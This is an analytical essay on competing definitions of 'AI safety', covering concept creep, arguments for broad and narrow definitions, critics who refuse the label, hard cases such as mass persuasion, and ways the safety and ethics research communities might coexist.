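People who favour a narrow definition often suggest that newcomers have stretched the settled meaning of "safety". Fearnley and Habli (2025) examined this claim in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* by comparing current usage with safety science, the discipline behind international standards for cars and industrial equipment. Safety scientists commonly define safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm. Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity, and what counts as acceptable varies with the setting and involves a value judgement. Harm traditionally means injury to people's health or damage to property or the environment.

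The psychologist Nick Haslam introduced the term "concept creep" in 2016 for the gradual widening of concepts related to harm. In the 1970s, for example, bullying meant intentional, repeated aggression by a child against a less powerful one. The concept then spread vertically to milder behaviour, such as unintentional or one-off acts, and horizontally to new kinds of behaviour, such as shunning a colleague at work or intimidating someone online.

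Fearnley and Habli found that the meaning of AI safety had expanded both vertically and horizontally. Vertically, it came to include milder effects, such as low mood or emotional dependence on a chatbot, as well as the severe psychological injury that safety scientists already counted. Horizontally, it came to include systemic injustice, such as biased hiring, and existential risk. On this account, Yudkowsky's use of the term departs from engineering usage just as the ethics community's does.

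That conclusion is stronger for some catastrophes than for others. Safety engineers have always tried to prevent mass death, so an AI model that helped to start a deadly epidemic would be unsafe in the traditional sense. Fearnley and Habli call existential risk a new category partly because it also covers the loss of human agency and of people's ability to create value. Their baseline is also broader than the narrow definition because it includes severe psychological injury, so it could cover chatbot-linked deaths that the American laws probably leave out.

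Two recent papers also use engineering definitions to argue against narrow ones. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) cites ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international standard that requires designers to consider the whole system, including reasonably foreseeable misuse. Companies' frontier frameworks concentrate on the model and its perimeter, which the paper considers closer to security than to safety. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) objects to equating safety with alignment, since a system can do exactly what its makers intended and still cause harm. For example, a hiring tool might faithfully copy an employer's past choices, including discriminatory ones.

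Nelson gave a different history, in which academic researchers and then technology companies' trust and safety teams had always defined safety broadly, and Britain's AI Safety Institute narrowed the definition in autumn 2023 to technical issues about future advanced systems. By this account, a wider American definition was consistent with past usage.

Nelson is probably right about the work, but the argument about the name is weaker. Albergotti wrote that for most of the previous decade, a small group worried about catastrophe had used the term "AI safety", while people who studied bias or surveillance thought of themselves as working in separate fields. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* also traces AI safety to Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. But *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential 2016 research agenda, concerned accidents of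 any size caused by poorly designed systems. Nelson's description of the British institute also fits the institute's emphasis better than it fits the founding paper, which listed biased outputs among the things to test.

The original meaning of "safety" does not settle what governments should mean by it now, because that meaning may not be the most useful one. Fearnley and Habli do not say whether the change in meaning was for the better. Under a broad definition, developers may have to state which harms they have considered and why the remaining risk is acceptable. But a broad definition can also become too vague to guide anyone. Fearnley and Habli quote the philosopher John Tasioulas, who complained that the declaration from the Bletchley summit had stretched safety to "pretty much all values under the sun".

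### The case for a broad definition

Harding and Kirk-Giannini ask which concept of AI safety would be best to have. Their answer, the Safety Conception, is that a research project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development or use of AI. Their argument has four main premises:

1. A good definition should explain what existing safety research has in common and should help to reduce harm.
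2. What that research has in common is the aim of reducing harm.
3. Large and small harms from AI often have the same causes, so knowledge about one kind helps with others.
4. Any narrower definition pushes aside projects and experts that could reduce harm.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini found that researchers depart from this conception in two ways, by reserving the field for catastrophes from future systems or by treating it as a branch of engineering. The first can work as gatekeeping. Two teams might run similar experiments on current models, but only the one that already sees safety this way will present its results as lessons about future systems, so only its work will count as safety research.

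The premise about common aims is persuasive. Methods for detecting unusual inputs or training a model on people's preferences are useful against both small and large harms. Some central safety research, such as theoretical work on whether intelligent agents would seek power, uses no engineering methods. The Safety Conception also excludes more than its critics suppose, including most questions about who may legitimately hold power, what justice victims deserve and how AI could improve people's lives.

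However, the broad definition shifts some of the dispute to what counts as "harm". Harding and Kirk-Giannini note that safety research generally assumes an outcome is harmful and that researchers can measure it. People disagree about whether anyone can measure fairness, so some research on fairness in hiring might not qualify even under the broad definition.

Some evidence suggests that the two kinds of harm are connected. Measures against toxic language can harm speakers of African American English, and *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* cites a proof that training a model to be both private and robust is harder than training it to be either alone. An institute that checked only one of these properties could miss damage to the other.

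Knowledge still rarely passes between the two fields, though. None of the 59 papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classified as connecting safety and ethics dealt with robustness against attacks, compared with about 20% of the papers that did not connect them. *Mind the Gap!* also describes an engineering objection to ethics research, which is that calls for justice or inclusion are often too vague for a developer to know what to change in a model.

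To defend the fourth premise, Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare three imaginary research communities. The first chooses projects and experts purely by how much harm they are likely to prevent, the second considers only future catastrophes, and the third accepts only engineering methods. They argue that the first would do best because it would never reject a useful project for being the wrong type. It would still prioritize work on catastrophes if that work prevented more harm than the alternatives, although they suspect that it would not.

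Choosing between programmes on merit is hard when one of them targets a very unlikely disaster. Suppose one programme reliably prevents 100 deaths a year, while another reduces the yearly chance of a disaster that would kill 10 million people by 1 in 20,000. On average, the second programme prevents 500 deaths a year. If the true reduction is ten times smaller, it prevents only 50. Nobody can measure such small probabilities well, so two officials choosing on merit could reach opposite decisions.

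The argument is also about a research field, not a public body with one budget and limited powers. A government could accept the Safety Conception for the field and still give one institute a narrow task, just as a health ministry can fund a cancer institute without defining medicine as the treatment of cancer. The narrow and broad positions conflict mainly when that institute's task becomes the official meaning of "AI safety" and determines whom ministers consult about AI in general.

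*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues that AI safety should focus on current harms, especially to marginalised communities, and that safety depends on how people use a system. An official body that adopted this definition and covered only current harms could not prepare for unprecedented ones.

### Refusing the label

Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, advised critics of AI's present harms not to gather under the name at all. Chen is policy director of Data & Society, an American research institute, and wrote two weeks after Kamala Harris had urged governments to address "the full spectrum of AI risk". Many critics welcomed Harris's speech because it put discrimination on the safety agenda. Chen's reasons for doubting that this was a victory come down to three premises:

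1. Once governments call something a safety problem, they tend to treat it as a matter of administration.
2. Many of AI's worst harms come from the way companies profit from constant data collection and weaker workers.
3. Audits, standards and reporting rules leave that way of making money in place.

Chen supports the first premise with a historical parallel from the political scientist Naomi Murakawa. After the Second World War, President Truman's administration tried to protect Black Americans from white mobs by promising a right to safety from "lawless violence". Murakawa argues that the phrase made lawful violence by the state seem legitimate. Reformers focused on improving police procedures, and the police and prisons grew.

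One parallel from another field is limited evidence, but the mechanism is plausible for AI. An auditor can check whether a hiring tool scores Black and white applicants equally, but the audit gives the employer no reason to ask whether it should be collecting so much information about applicants. The second premise is partly a claim about causes and partly a political objection to the business model, and people who accept that model could still want the audits.

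Rejecting the term "AI safety" has a drawback, because officials will go on using it to allocate money and seats whether or not critics join in. Including bias in AISI's founding paper did not protect the subject in 2025, which supports Chen's suspicion of the term, but it did let critics point to a broken promise. Rather than reject the term, Serena Oduro, who also works at Data & Society, joined Silva in demanding that AI safety address racism against Black people.

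Chen's position is easier to reconcile with the Safety Conception than it first appears, because Harding and Kirk-Giannini leave questions of power and legitimacy outside safety. A campaigner could therefore ask a safety institute to test hiring tools for bias, and campaign against surveillance at work without calling it a safety issue.

### Three hard cases

Mass persuasion, the slow erosion of institutions and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse are hard to classify under any definition that relies on a single test. The table compares four definitions.

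| Case | Catastrophes only | UK security remit since 2025 | Traditional safety science | Any harm from AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual abuse imagery | No | Yes | Yes, if it causes severe injury to a child | Yes |
| Mass persuasion | Only if it leads to a catastrophe | Probably, if a hostile state or criminal is responsible | Usually not | Yes, if the persuasion is harmful |
| Slow erosion of institutions | Not if the harm must come from one event | Probably not | Usually not | Yes, for the harms that follow |

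Sexual abuse imagery harms victims one at a time, and an offender does not need the most advanced model to produce it, so neither scale nor frontier capability explains why Britain includes it in AISI's remit. The Center for AI Policy suggests that the new remit covers harms with a clear perpetrator. That description fits sexual abuse imagery, fraud and cyberattacks, but not loss of control, which AISI still studies. A remit can evidently combine catastrophic and individual harms when the police and the public already agree that both are serious.

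Persuasion is harder because it is not always harmful. A chatbot might, for example, talk someone out of a false belief about a vaccine. Persuasion can also matter when few people change their minds. If a chatbot changed one vote among every 200 of its 10 million users, it would change 50,000 votes, enough to decide a close election. The British remit could cover such a campaign if a foreign government ran it, but would be hard to apply to a popular chatbot with a slant nobody intended. Someone has to judge when influence becomes manipulation, because testers cannot determine that by measuring how many people changed their minds.

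In the third case, courts, newspapers and ministries rely on AI so much that few people can check its work, and citizens gradually lose the ability to hold anyone responsible, without any single disaster. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that some catastrophic risks, such as permanent political disempowerment, are larger versions of harms that researchers on misinformation and democracy already study. Anyone who wants a narrow definition because catastrophes are severe therefore has reason to include slow ones, but a rule that requires a single incident excludes them. AISI's research on societal resilience with Microsoft, announced in May 2026, may cover part of the problem. But a test before release would reveal little about it, because the harm depends on how institutions change over years.

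### Which premises evidence can settle

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* calls for a shared vocabulary that separates factual disputes from conflicts of values. The table sorts the main premises this way and lists what might help settle each.

| Premise | Kind | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe work needs scarce skills | Factual | Recruitment records, and trials of whether the same staff can test for both kinds of harm |
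| A broad remit weakens that work | Factual | Output of similar institutes before and after their remits changed |
| A broad definition attracts partisan conflict | Factual | Budgets and votes for broad and narrow bodies under the same government |
| Other bodies cover present harms | Factual | A list of who tests for each harm, with their money, powers and access to models |
| Different harms share causes | Factual | Experiments that apply one field's methods to the other's problems |
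| The safety label narrows political debate | Factual | Comparisons of campaigns that accepted and refused it |
| Catastrophes should come first | Value judgement that relies on estimates of likelihood | Better estimates, then a public decision about how much weight unlikely disasters deserve |
| Safety should mean reducing every kind of harm | Value judgement | A public decision about the purpose of the definition |
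| Companies should not profit from AI in this way | Value judgement that relies on claims about causes | Evidence about the effects on workers and privacy, then a political decision |

Most of the premises are factual claims that could be tested, but hardly anyone has collected the evidence. A government could start by listing who covers each harm, which needs no new research method and would show whether a narrow institute leaves gaps. The evidence on whether talk of extinction distracts the public is a little better because it includes experiments, but it concerns public attention, not the work of agencies.

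### Ways of living with the disagreement

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe four ways in which safety and ethics researchers deal with each other, and a government faces similar choices. When they checked a language model's classification of papers by hand, their agreement with it was only fair to moderate at first, but improved after they read the model's reasons. The four descriptions are useful, but the boundaries between them are therefore blurred.

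Radical confrontation means trying to discredit the other side. It can expose whose evidence officials trust and how funders influence a debate. It can also turn into personal attacks. Ethics researchers may accuse the founders of AI safety of bad intentions, or safety researchers may dismiss their critics as people who deny what AI can do. If a ministry chose its definition this way, the definition would probably be replaced when the other side's allies took office.

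Disengagement is by far the most common approach in research papers. It lets each group get on with its work and may protect its funding from political quarrels, but false stereotypes survive and nobody examines the disagreement. An institute that never mentioned bias would be taking this approach.

Britain's arrangement since 2025 is closer to compartmentalised coexistence, in which each side acknowledges the other but keeps to a separate agenda. This allows broad coalitions and a clear division of labour, but problems that concern both sides can be missed. For example, if AISI tests a filter that blocks dangerous requests and another body handles discrimination, neither may check whether the filter wrongly blocks people who write in African American English.

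Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour critical bridging, in which safety and ethics researchers work together on shared problems without pretending to agree. They recommend it only for research problems and leave open whether the communities or their philosophies could or should come together. Test validity is a promising subject because each field has found faults in its own methods. Ethics researchers have complained that many benchmarks lack a definition of what they measure, while safety researchers found that a tool meant to detect whether a model represents a statement as true might be detecting the word "not". The toxicologists and endocrinologists who met in Berlin similarly agreed how to identify a hormone disruptor and left the argument about safe doses for later.

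Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh accept that bridging might weaken useful regulation where the two sides want incompatible things, and that confrontation or separation may sometimes work better. Kasirzadeh also has a post at Google DeepMind, and AI companies benefit from calmer critics, but that doesn't count against the research problems the paper identifies.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini go further than bridging the two fields. They want AI companies to merge their ethics and safety teams, and the fields to share conferences and funders. *Mind the Gap!* also recommends shared venues and research programmes. Merged teams could notice conflicts between safeguards sooner, but the smaller or less fashionable subject would lose its own budget and depend on the manager's priorities.

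Naming each danger precisely, as Aguirre suggests, requires no agreement about the word "safety". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which more than 100 participants from 13 countries discussed in May, comes close to this by stating its limits at the start. It covers technical research, mainly on general-purpose AI, and excludes policy research and narrow systems such as self-driving cars. A specialist in older recruitment software can see at once that it does not cover their subject. An official mandate could do the same and also name the body responsible for each excluded harm. Naming a body would not guarantee it the money or staff to do the work, just as Peter Kyle's 2025 letter did not guarantee them for work on bias.
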